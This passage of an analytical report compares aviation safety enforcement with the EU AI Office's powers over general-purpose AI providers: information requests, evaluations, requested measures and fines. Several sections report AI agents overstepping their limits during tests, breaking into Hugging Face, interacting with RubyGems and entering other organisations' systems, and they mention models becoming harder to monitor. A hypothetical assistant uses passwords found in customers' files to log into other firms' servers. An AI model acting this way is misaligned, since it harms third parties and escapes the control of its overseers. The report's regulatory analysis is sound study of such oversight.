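The EU Air Safety List is a separate instrument, a public list of airlines that may not fly in the EU or may do so only under restrictions. The Commission draws it up after consulting a committee of experts from the member states. The Commission can list every airline that a particular country has certified if it does not trust that country's authority. An airline under an operating ban cannot get an authorisation from EASA. If the ban covers all its flights, EASA must audit the airline before it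 can approve a new application.

#### Pakistan International Airlines

EASA suspended the authorisation of Pakistan International Airlines (PIA), the state-owned national carrier, in the summer of 2020. A PIA aircraft had crashed in Karachi that May, and allegations followed that nearly a third of the licences held by the airline's pilots were fake or dubious.

EASA acted within days. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, it wrote to PIA on 26 June that it intended to suspend the authorisation and invited the airline to comment. PIA replied on 28 June. EASA considered the reply insufficient and suspended the authorisation for six months, but let PIA continue flights to Europe until 3 July. It based the suspension on a level 1 finding against the airline and evidence that Pakistan could not certify and oversee it properly.

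The suspension lasted more than four years. The UK's copy of the rule, *ART.235 Limitation, suspension and revocation of authorisations*, allows a maximum of six months, which the authority may extend by three. In PIA's case EASA neither lifted the suspension when that time was up nor revoked the authorisation. EASA probably had little choice but to improvise, since PIA could retrain its pilots but could not resolve the second ground, which required reform of the Pakistan Civil Aviation Authority.

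*Update on Third Country Operator Authorisation No. EASA.TCO.PAK-0001.01* (Ky, 2022), a letter from EASA's executive director to PIA's chief executive, sets out what still had to happen. ICAO had just withdrawn its "significant safety concern" about pilot licensing in Pakistan, after visiting the country in late 2021. Ky called this an important step but not sufficient. EASA wanted to study ICAO's whole audit report and then audit the airline, including whether Pakistan had corrected the weaknesses in its oversight. PIA had to agree to the audit, the earlier assessments had to suggest that it could go well, and EASA's staff had to be able to travel safely. The pandemic was making visits difficult. The Commission also had to take part, because it was holding talks with Pakistan under the Air Safety List rules.

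Pakistan was not on the list at that point, but PIA still could not fly to Europe because it had lost its authorisation.

EASA lifted the suspension in November 2024, saying it had "re-established sufficient confidence" in the Pakistani authority's oversight, according to Oman Observer's *EU lifts four-year ban on Pakistan state airline*. PIA still could not fly to the United States at that point. In January 2025, a full aircraft with more than 300 passengers flew from Islamabad to Paris, ABC News' *State-run Pakistan International Airlines resumes direct flights to Europe* reports.

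The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, puts the loss at about 400 billion rupees for PIA and 50 billion for other Pakistani airlines. These figures are unaudited, and the effect of the suspension is hard to separate from that of the pandemic, which cut air travel worldwide in 2020 and 2021. PIA was also in financial trouble before it lost its European routes. But it clearly lost several years of business on those routes, and for most of that time it depended on reforms by its own regulator.

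### The limit on Boeing's 737 MAX production

The FAA has limited growth at a much larger company, Boeing. As a manufacturer rather than an airline, Boeing needs FAA approval to build aircraft and a certificate that each new one is fit to fly. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a new Boeing 737-9 MAX on an Alaska Airlines flight from Portland.

The FAA's response the next day was directed at the aircraft. It issued an emergency airworthiness directive, an order to everyone who operates a certain type of aircraft, which grounded about 171 aircraft until the airlines had inspected them (FAA, *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024). The FAA first estimated that each inspection would take four to eight hours. It then kept the aircraft grounded until it had approved a more detailed procedure, which it did on 24 January after reviewing data from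 40 inspections.

On the same day, the FAA also told Boeing that it would not allow any increase in 737 MAX production, or any new production lines, until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems (FAA, 2024). Boeing could still deliver the aircraft it was already building. The FAA did not say how long the limit would last or how many aircraft it allowed per month, according to Oman Observer's *FAA bars Boeing from increasing MAX output but ends partial grounding*. The ceiling became 38 aircraft a month, the rate Boeing had planned to reach by the end of 2023.

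The FAA then followed a process much like the European one for findings. A six-week audit of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems found faults in how they controlled manufacturing and handled and stored parts. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan and received it in May 2024. Boeing had to state what it had already done and how it would check that the changes lasted. Senior FAA officials met the company weekly to review its figures. At the end of 2024, the FAA was still issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself.

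In October 2025, after 21 months, the FAA raised the ceiling for the first time, to 42 aircraft a month (Fortune, 2025). On 27 May 2026, Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026) reported that the company had passed the FAA's review for a rate of 47. An FAA spokesperson told AviationPros that the agency supported the increase after extensive inspections of the production lines. Boeing expected to reach that rate within a couple of months.

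It has taken longer. In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company was building 47 a month but was "not stable yet", according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* (2026). CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026) reports that on 27 October he moved the target for stable production into 2027 and said Boeing aimed to reach 52 a month in the second half of that year. Boeing also said it would miss its 2026 goal of 500 deliveries from the 737 programme.

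It is unclear how much the limit reduced Boeing's output. Boeing's late-2023 supplier schedule called for 57.7 aircraft a month by October 2025, almost 16 more than the FAA allowed even after raising the limit that month. But Boeing often ran behind that schedule. In 2024 it built well below the limit of 38 a month, partly because of a strike, so for much of that year the limit was not what held production back. The same is true in late 2026, when Boeing is allowed to build 47 a month but cannot do so steadily.

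The limit gave the FAA leverage because Boeing wanted to increase production and had to open its factories and data to get the agency's consent. The FAA could maintain this pressure for almost two years because production continued, so airlines still received new aircraft and Boeing's suppliers still had work. It is harder to say how much the limit itself improved quality, because the FAA also put more inspectors in the factories and Boeing had its own reasons to avoid another accident.

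### The secondary place of fines

Fines play a smaller part in aviation. At EU level, EASA can ask the Commission to fine companies that hold an EASA certificate or authorisation. The rules in *Decisions on fines and periodic penalty payments* allow a fine of up to 4% of annual income or turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. If the breach is continuing when the Commission decides, it can add a periodic penalty payment of up to 2.5% of average daily income or turnover for each day. A company with a turnover of €730 million could face a fine of up to €29.2 million and then up to €50,000 a day.

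The EU made these rules under an earlier aviation law. Its replacement, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, covers fines and periodic penalty payments in Article 84 and very probably keeps the same ceilings. It reserves these penalties for cases where the other measures are inadequate or disproportionate. The ceiling for a fine is higher than the 3% in the AI Act, but aviation authorities rely far more on certificates than on fines.

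One reason is speed. The table of contents of the fining procedure, published by EASA, lists a statement of objections, an oral hearing and a report before the decision. In PIA's case, the agency went from its first letter to a suspension in about a week.

Most European airlines have a certificate from a national authority, so these EU fines do not apply to them, and whether the authority can fine them depends on national law. When it can, the fine is usually in addition to the measures against the certificate. For example, an authority might suspend an airline's certificate over forged records to protect passengers, and also fine the airline for the forgery.

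In September 2025 the US FAA proposed civil penalties of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the door plug accident. The violations included hundreds of quality system breaches at Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems factories. The sum is far below the price of a single 737 MAX. The FAA's limit on production was a much stronger threat, since each extra aircraft a month would have brought Boeing more revenue than the whole penalty.

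### Large airlines and indispensable services

The airlines that lost their whole certificates in 2026 were small. Mali Air had a handful of private jets, LEAF flew charters with an Airbus A340, and Izhavia and Magnicharters are minor carriers in their own countries. The large companies lost less. PIA, with 7,000 employees, could not fly to the EU but kept its Pakistani certificate and its other routes. Boeing kept building aircraft, and Southwest Airlines kept flying despite its long breach of the weight and balance rules.

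These few cases cannot show how often authorities spare large airlines, and there are innocent explanations for the pattern. Large airlines have more money and staff to correct a fault before it reaches level 1, and a fault is less likely to affect all of a large fleet. Authorities may also hesitate because of the consequences. If a country's largest airline stopped flying, hundreds of thousands of passengers might be stranded because rival airlines would not have enough spare seats. An airline that knows this may doubt that the authority would ever suspend its whole certificate.

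Partial measures help with this problem. An authority that would not dare to ground an entire airline can still credibly threaten to ground one aircraft type or refuse to approve a new base.

If an airline stops flying, its competitors can take over some of its passengers. But normally nobody can step in for the company that controls a country's airspace, and no airline can fly there if that company stops working. The EU therefore has separate rules for air navigation services, which include air traffic control.

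According to Bentley (2024), of the training firm Sofema, these rules require the authority to act immediately on a level 1 finding. It may limit, suspend or revoke the provider's certificate, but it must ensure that the service continues, as long as this does not compromise safety. The service can continue while the provider corrects the problem if immediate measures eliminate the added risk or make it very small. For example, if a control centre has too few qualified controllers for its busiest sector, the authority could cut the number of aircraft allowed into that sector each hour while the centre trains more staff. This would delay flights but keep the airspace open.

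Under the exception, the authority still may not keep an unsafe service running just because the country needs it. If no quick measure can reduce the risk, it must stop the service, even though aircraft will be diverted or stay on the ground.

The rules are also more lenient with air navigation providers that miss deadlines. The authority must raise an airline's overdue level 2 finding to level 1, but it can choose whether to do so for an air navigation provider. A company that nobody can replace has less reason to fear losing its certificate. This may be one reason why EASA's guidance for the sector specifically mentions fines, which the authority can set according to how serious the findings are, how often they recur and how much progress the provider has made in correcting them.

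## How the AI Office moves from a question to a binding measure

An airline that breaks a rule receives a written finding with a grade and a deadline, whereas a provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model will more likely first hear of a problem in talks with the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office regards its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice". It may use its formal powers if these talks are not sufficient.

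Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act let the Commission demand information, evaluate a model, request measures and make a provider's promises binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as "designed to escalate in sequence". The articles suggest an order, but the Commission can skip steps, and hardly anything obliges it to take the next one.

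### How a case starts

The AI Office can examine a provider on its own initiative, including to check whether it follows the Code of Practice. A downstream provider can also lodge a complaint, which must describe the facts, name the rule and explain why the downstream provider thinks the model's provider broke it. The office has opened a separate channel for these complaints and a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities cannot enforce the GPAI rules themselves, but they may ask the Commission to act.

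The Commission's scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should count as a model with systemic risk. The alert needs only a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using its powers in response. The Commission may decide not to use them, whereas an aviation authority that learns of a breach must issue a finding, whoever reported it.

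Suppose a small company sells a bookkeeping assistant that runs on a large provider's model with systemic risk. The company complains that the model has several times found passwords in customers' files and used them to log in to other firms' servers. An aviation authority with a comparable report about an airline would investigate and grade any breach it found. The AI Office would probably talk to the provider and then send written questions.

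### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents that providers must keep, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not specify the length of the deadline. Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for the answers.

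The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. This could mislead a provider into thinking that a reply is optional. The office can also send "simple" requests about certain AI systems, meaning finished products, and companies are free not to answer those, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. Under Article 91, there is no voluntary version for GPAI models, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said before the powers took effect that requests "will become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe.

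A request for information takes the place of an aviation audit, but it shows the AI Office less. An aviation inspector can open 20 training files of her own choosing, while the AI Office has to know what to ask for and reads what the provider sends. In the bookkeeping case, the provider might answer that such logins are extremely rare, and the office could not tell from the reply whether the provider had looked for them properly.

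### Evaluations

The AI Office can then test the model itself. Under Article 92, it must first consult the AI Board and have one of two grounds. It can evaluate any GPAI model to check compliance if the provider's information is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from the panel. The second ground does not require it to show that earlier answers were inadequate, so it could start with an evaluation.

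The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission gets access to a model to evaluate it. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has to specify the technical means of access and the time limit in a decision. It can ask for access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure on which it runs. This access can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

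AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the employee standard when the Commission consulted on a draft in March. It called the standard inconsistent because it depends on how each provider organises its staff, and wanted access limited to what an evaluation needs (PPC Land, 2026). It also complained that providers could not contest the terms before complying. The final regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, but keeps the reference to employees. Providers can object to an outside expert who is not independent, for example because of a recent contract with a competitor, but the regulation has no similar procedure for objecting to the terms of access.

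The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly or find other experts through an open call. It is also building its own secure test environments and is in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment that relays a report by Heise. A right of access against the provider may still not be enough to test a model. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express reports that after US export control orders, the EU needed months before it could test Anthropic's model Mythos, and that an EU official conceded this could happen again. European inspectors do not face this problem with foreign airlines because they can board the aircraft when they land.

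### What the Commission can request

Article 93(1) lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, they have these conditions:

- Under point (a), the provider must take measures "to comply with the obligations set out in Articles 53 and 54". There is no further condition.
- Under point (b), the provider must reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
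- Under point (c), the provider must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Again there is no further condition.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which sets additional duties for models with systemic risk. Christoph's summary, that the office can require a provider to "comply with its obligations", is therefore broader than the text. The Commission can ask a provider to publish a missing summary of its training data without an evaluation. But if a provider neglects its cybersecurity or risk assessment, the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can use point (b).

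According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Article 55 requires such reports. On a literal reading, the Commission could not use point (a) to tell OpenAI to file the report or improve its reporting procedure. To use point (b), it would have to evaluate a model because of a missing document and find a systemic risk.

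The Commission can still raise the matter in a dialogue, demand the missing facts under Article 91, or seek a fine, which does not depend on Article 93. Under Article 92, the Commission "may" request access to the model but does not have to, so an evaluation based on documents might be enough for Article 93(1)(b), though no court has tested this. The text of point (c) is not limited to Articles 53 and 54, but taking a model off the market over a late report would be hard to defend as "necessary and appropriate".

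The Commission therefore lacks a simple correction order for minor breaches of the duties that matter most for safety. Aviation authorities use level 2 findings for such breaches. An airline that reports an incident late gets a letter and up to three months to find out why its procedure failed, and the authority doesn't have to prove that the airline's aircraft are dangerous.

Before the Commission requests a measure, the provider has procedural rights under Article 94. These come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, the general law on checking products. Under that regulation, companies can comment before an authority acts against them, except in urgent cases.

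### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, asks for access to a model or requests a measure. The Act does not define this dialogue or explain how it differs from the informal compliance talks.

During a dialogue about measures, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the law. The procedure does not cover disputes about copyright or documentation, because the commitments must address a systemic risk.

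Suppose the evaluators in the bookkeeping case find that, in one of every 300 test tasks, the model uses passwords it was not given. The provider offers to block such logins by default, scan all sessions for attempts and report the results every month. The Commission might accept this because the provider knows its own model and can start the work the same week. If the Commission requested its own measures instead, it would have to defend them, perhaps in court.

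A commitment resembles an airline's corrective action plan, since the company writes it and the authority decides whether it is good enough. But an AI provider can choose not to offer one, and Article 93, unlike the aviation rules, does not require the company to look for the root cause. The Commission can also declare the matter finished when it accepts the commitment, before the remedy is in place. It could write deadlines and outside checks into the decision, and much will depend on whether it does. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation.

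### Proceedings that can end in a fine

The Commission may request information, evaluate a model or request a measure without first opening formal proceedings. Under Regulation 2026/1755, proceedings serve to prepare a possible fine. In urgent cases, the Commission may also order interim measures before opening them.

If the Commission believes after opening proceedings that the provider broke the rules, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. It must give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. PPC Land reports that the March draft set a minimum of 14 days. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes with evidence. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late, but it may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it passes.

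Once the provider has received the preliminary findings, it may also see the Commission's file. The provider's copies omit other companies' business secrets, but a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full documents under strict conditions.

Airlines can have much less time, as Pakistan International Airlines did in 2020. But EASA was protecting passengers from a danger it thought was present, whereas a fine punishes something that has already happened, so it can wait a few weeks.

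If the Commission sees no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision, after hearing the downstream provider if its complaint started the case. It can reopen them, for instance if:

- the requested measures do not work
- the provider breaks its binding commitments
- the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risk from the model changes significantly.

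In the bookkeeping case, the provider would risk new proceedings if it stopped scanning sessions after a year to save money.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a provider publishes its training summary late, in March 2027, the Commission has until March 2032 to fine it. A request about the summary in January 2030 would extend this to January 2035, and further requests could extend it to March 2037 at the latest. The period also pauses while the EU's Court of Justice is considering a Commission decision. The regulation sets no other deadline for the Commission to finish a case.

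### No grades and no fixed period for correction

Neither the AI Act nor Regulation 2026/1755 gives the Commission a scale for grading a provider's breach. The closest equivalent is the "serious and substantiated concern" in point (b), but it describes a risk that the model poses, not a breach by the provider. According to the article on Mondaq, the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement affect the size of a fine. Severity therefore formally counts at the end of a case, whereas an aviation authority grades the breach at the start, and the grade determines what the authority must do next.

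The AI rules also have no standard period for correction. The Commission decides case by case how long a provider has to answer questions, grant access or carry out a measure. The regulation requires it to consider the facts, the law and everyone's interests, in particular the right to be heard and the need to move the case along. This is sensible because the field is new and nobody yet knows how long a typical repair takes. A provider can write a missing training summary in weeks, but may need months to retrain a model that keeps evading its controls, and might not succeed. Aviation authorities can more easily work with an initial limit of three months because they have dealt with missing training records for decades.

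The lack of automatic escalation probably matters more. If an airline misses its deadline, the aviation authority must raise the finding to level 1 and restrict the activity. If an AI provider ignores a requested measure, the Commission may open proceedings, request something stricter or continue the dialogue. The provider can lobby against each of these decisions separately. Companies and governments can argue that the next step is disproportionate or badly timed for trade relations with the United States. An aviation authority under similar pressure can reply that the law requires it to act.

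Aviation authorities have such a choice with air traffic control, which nobody else can provide. The Commission has it with every GPAI provider, including those whose customers could switch to a rival model within days.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while the Mondaq article gives 29 August. The earlier date is very probably correct, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had already received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*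 (2026) reports that Virkkunen published a LinkedIn post about the Commission's aims on the weekend of 29 August, a Saturday, and Mondaq's date may come from that post.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. The requests covered safety and security, as well as copyright and training data. Boursorama applies the figure to both subjects together, but according to Mondaq, the 30 or so companies were those that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks, and developers of the most advanced models received a separate set of questions about safety. In either case, some of the formal requests went to companies that the Commission had not reached through dialogue, its preferred method.

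The Commission initially named no recipients, but that had changed by 9 October, when Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic over attacks by AI. According to the Swiss site cash.ch, both companies had admitted that their software attacked other firms during tests. In July, an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. The European Commission's page on the scientific panel states that the panel held a special meeting on such incidents, also on 9 October.

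Five days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. According to the summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. The office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The EU was "investigating" in the everyday sense, since the office was still at the Article 91 stage.

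The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

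The Commission very probably only asked questions in 2026, at least up to late November. Virkkunen told ECO that investigations were possible but that information requests always come first. In Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, three civil-society groups were still urging the Commission to go on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The first requests had been sent exactly three months earlier, on 24 August. An airline with a level 2 finding from that date would have had to correct it by 24 November or agree an extension. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because an aviation authority's three months begin only after it has established a breach, and the office is still trying to find out what happened.

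The pace is also not unusual for the Commission. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. According to Christoph, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

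The Commission rejects this argument, but its representatives have explained its position in different ways. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main phase of its training, until the model is retired. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market, The New Indian Express reports. An unnamed official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. All three versions would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but they differ on whether the Commission could act against a provider whose tests are badly secured but have not yet caused any harm.

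Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market, which makes it hard to apply to an unreleased model.

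The wording of Article 2(8) seems to favor the critics when a model has never been on the market. The exemption does not depend on whether a test has effects outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks out by accident is also not obviously "testing in real world conditions", which sounds more like a planned trial. But the Commission has good arguments too. Providers must notify it of some models before they are finished, so at least one duty begins before release. The exemption also does not apply if the model under test was already on the market, which the Commission can find out with a request for information.

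Even if the Commission is right, the measures in Article 93 fit these cases poorly. Restricting the sale of a model does little if the model exists only on the developer's own computers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and was using another. He wants regulators to clarify what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until the provider has solved the safety problems. That would be a mitigation measure under point (b), and the Commission would have to evaluate the model before requiring it. A provider that disagreed could take the dispute to the EU courts.

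A separate exemption gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, according to PPC Land. This is unlikely to hinder the Commission's requests about recent incidents much, because developers replace their most capable models so often. It matters more for copyright, since a provider can still sell an older model without having published a summary of its training data.

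## Fines for general-purpose AI providers

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model under Article 101 of the AI Act without first requesting a measure. Fines matter most for the extra duties on models with systemic risk, such as reporting serious incidents, because the Commission cannot simply order a provider to comply with those duties.

### Four punishable acts

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the Act's penalty rules as amended in July 2026. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that has:

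- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The first item covers the provider's actual duties, from the training summary to cybersecurity. The other three protect the Commission's ability to investigate and to get faults corrected. In the example of the bookkeeping assistant that used passwords from customers' files, the model's provider might tell the AI Office that this had happened twice when its logs showed 400 cases. The Commission could fine the provider for that answer even without establishing that it had managed the risk badly.

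Breaking a binding commitment is not among the four punishable acts. If a provider breaks one, the Commission can reopen proceedings, and it would probably argue that the provider has also failed to comply with a requested measure or with the Act itself. The provider could reply that its offer was voluntary and that nobody requested a measure. The 2026 amendments help the provider because they list the breach of a binding commitment as a separate punishable act for AI systems.

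The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. An aviation authority, by contrast, can restrict an airline that has made an honest mistake, because the aim is to protect passengers. When AI agents escape from tests, the dispute will mostly be about negligence. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act requires providers of very capable models to have outside experts test the models and to monitor them once they are on the market. A provider that had done both would have a decent defence if its agent still broke into another company's servers. The defence would be poor if the provider had not checked its agents' activity for weeks, and not knowing what they did would probably count against it.

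The Commission has had the power to fine only since 2 August 2026, although the duties began a year earlier. OpenAI could therefore also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did before then, including its agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July and the RubyGems incident in May, which it failed to report. The Commission would have a better case over a report that was still missing after 2 August, because that failure continued once the power applied. It can also fine OpenAI for any false or incomplete answer to the questions it has sent since then.

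### A ceiling of about 11 days' turnover

A fine may not exceed 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for providers with turnover above €500 million.

The heaviest fine for a large provider is 3% of annual turnover, which is only about 11 days of sales. It is a much larger share of profit. A company with a 10% profit margin would lose 30% of a year's profit, or about 110 days' worth. A company that makes a loss would have to pay the fine out of its investors' money.

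The ceiling is far harsher for a small provider. A firm with a turnover of €30 million could in theory have to pay half of it. When authorities fine small and medium-sized companies over AI systems, the lower of the two amounts applies, which for this firm would be €900,000. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small provider would have to rely on the Commission's duty to keep the fine proportionate.

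Large companies that also develop models face a ceiling on fines based on the turnover of their whole business. Meta's revenue in 2025 exceeded $200 billion, according to the Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Three per cent of that is more than $6 billion, however little Meta earns from its models. Such a company might argue that only the turnover of the subsidiary that develops the model counts. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", and the amended Act elsewhere distinguishes a provider from the "undertaking" (the whole business) to which it belongs. The Commission would very probably resist this reading, because a company could otherwise avoid large fines by moving its models into a subsidiary with hardly any sales.

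#### Turnover from the year before

The ceiling depends on the preceding year's turnover, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported. In late September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Both figures are unaudited run rates, which project a recent period's revenue over a full year. A growing company's turnover for a year is normally lower than its run rate at the end of that year.

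If OpenAI's 2025 turnover was $20 billion, the maximum fine in September 2026 would have been $600 million. At a pace of $70 billion a year, OpenAI would have taken in that much revenue in just over three days.

The Commission very probably had not opened proceedings by late November 2026, so its first fine will almost certainly be based on turnover in 2026 or later. Article 101 does not specify which event the "preceding" year comes before, but it is presumably the Commission's decision, as in EU competition law. A slow case would then raise the ceiling for a growing provider and lower it for one whose sales collapse. For example, if a provider breaks a rule in 2026 and the Commission decides in 2029, the ceiling depends on turnover in 2028.

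#### How the Commission sets the amount

Article 101 sets no tariff or starting amount for fines. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate and appropriate. A training summary published a month late should therefore draw a much smaller fine than a year of neglected cybersecurity, but the Act does not specify whether the smaller fine should be a tenth of the ceiling or a thousandth.

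The Commission must also take into account commitments that the provider made during a case or in a code of practice. This gives companies a reason to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, though they cannot know how large the discount would be. The text refers to commitments "made" and does not mention whether the provider kept them. A signatory that ignored the code could still ask for a lower fine, and the Commission could answer that breaking its commitments justifies a higher one.

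The Act lists more factors for fines on AI systems, including the company's cooperation, any financial benefit from the breach, what the company did to limit the harm, and whether the authority learned of the breach from the company itself. The Commission could consider the same points under Article 101 as part of gravity or proportionality, but the article does not require it to. This is unfortunate because a provider would have more reason to report its own breach if it knew that doing so would reduce the fine. The Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press.

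### Daily payments for AI systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators. The office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model or on one from the same business group, and it also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover and certain systems of banks and police forces.

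For these systems, the new Article 75c creates a procedure closer to an aviation finding. If the AI Office finds that a company does not comply, it must adopt a decision establishing this and, where relevant, order the company to correct the fault within a reasonable period and report what it has done. Under Article 101, by contrast, the Commission "may" impose a fine, and the article does not provide for corrective orders.

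The financial sanctions differ too:

| | GPAI model (Article 101) | AI system on the company's own model (Article 75c) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches, but 7% or €35 million for banned practices |
| Fine for wrong or misleading answers | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Breaking a binding commitment | Not listed | 3% or €15 million |
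| Periodic penalty payments | Apparently none | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |
| Costs of the investigation | No rule | The AI Office can reclaim them if the company broke the rules |
| Publication | No duty to publish | The AI Office must publish the decision and name the company |

The 7% ceiling recently became relevant to more companies. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and the AI Office is among the enforcers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A company could therefore be fined almost 26 days' turnover for its image generator, but at most 11 days' turnover for the model inside it.

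#### How 219 days equal a 3% fine

A periodic penalty payment grows each day a company continues to disobey an order. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can use such payments to make a company answer a formal request for information, submit to an inspection, correct a fault, or keep a binding commitment. EU aviation law also allows daily payments, with a lower ceiling of 2.5%.

*Article 75c*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the daily limit at 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" for the previous year. The wording is clumsy, but "average daily" very probably applies to turnover as well as income. Otherwise the office could take a whole year's turnover in 20 days, which would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that payments be proportionate.

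For example, a company with a turnover of €20 billion in the preceding year earned an average of €54.8 million a day, so its highest daily payment is about €2.7 million. At that rate, it owes about €27 million if it complies after ten days. After 219 days it owes €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover and the most the Commission could fine it under Article 101. After a full year the payments reach 5% of turnover, and they continue to grow until the company complies.

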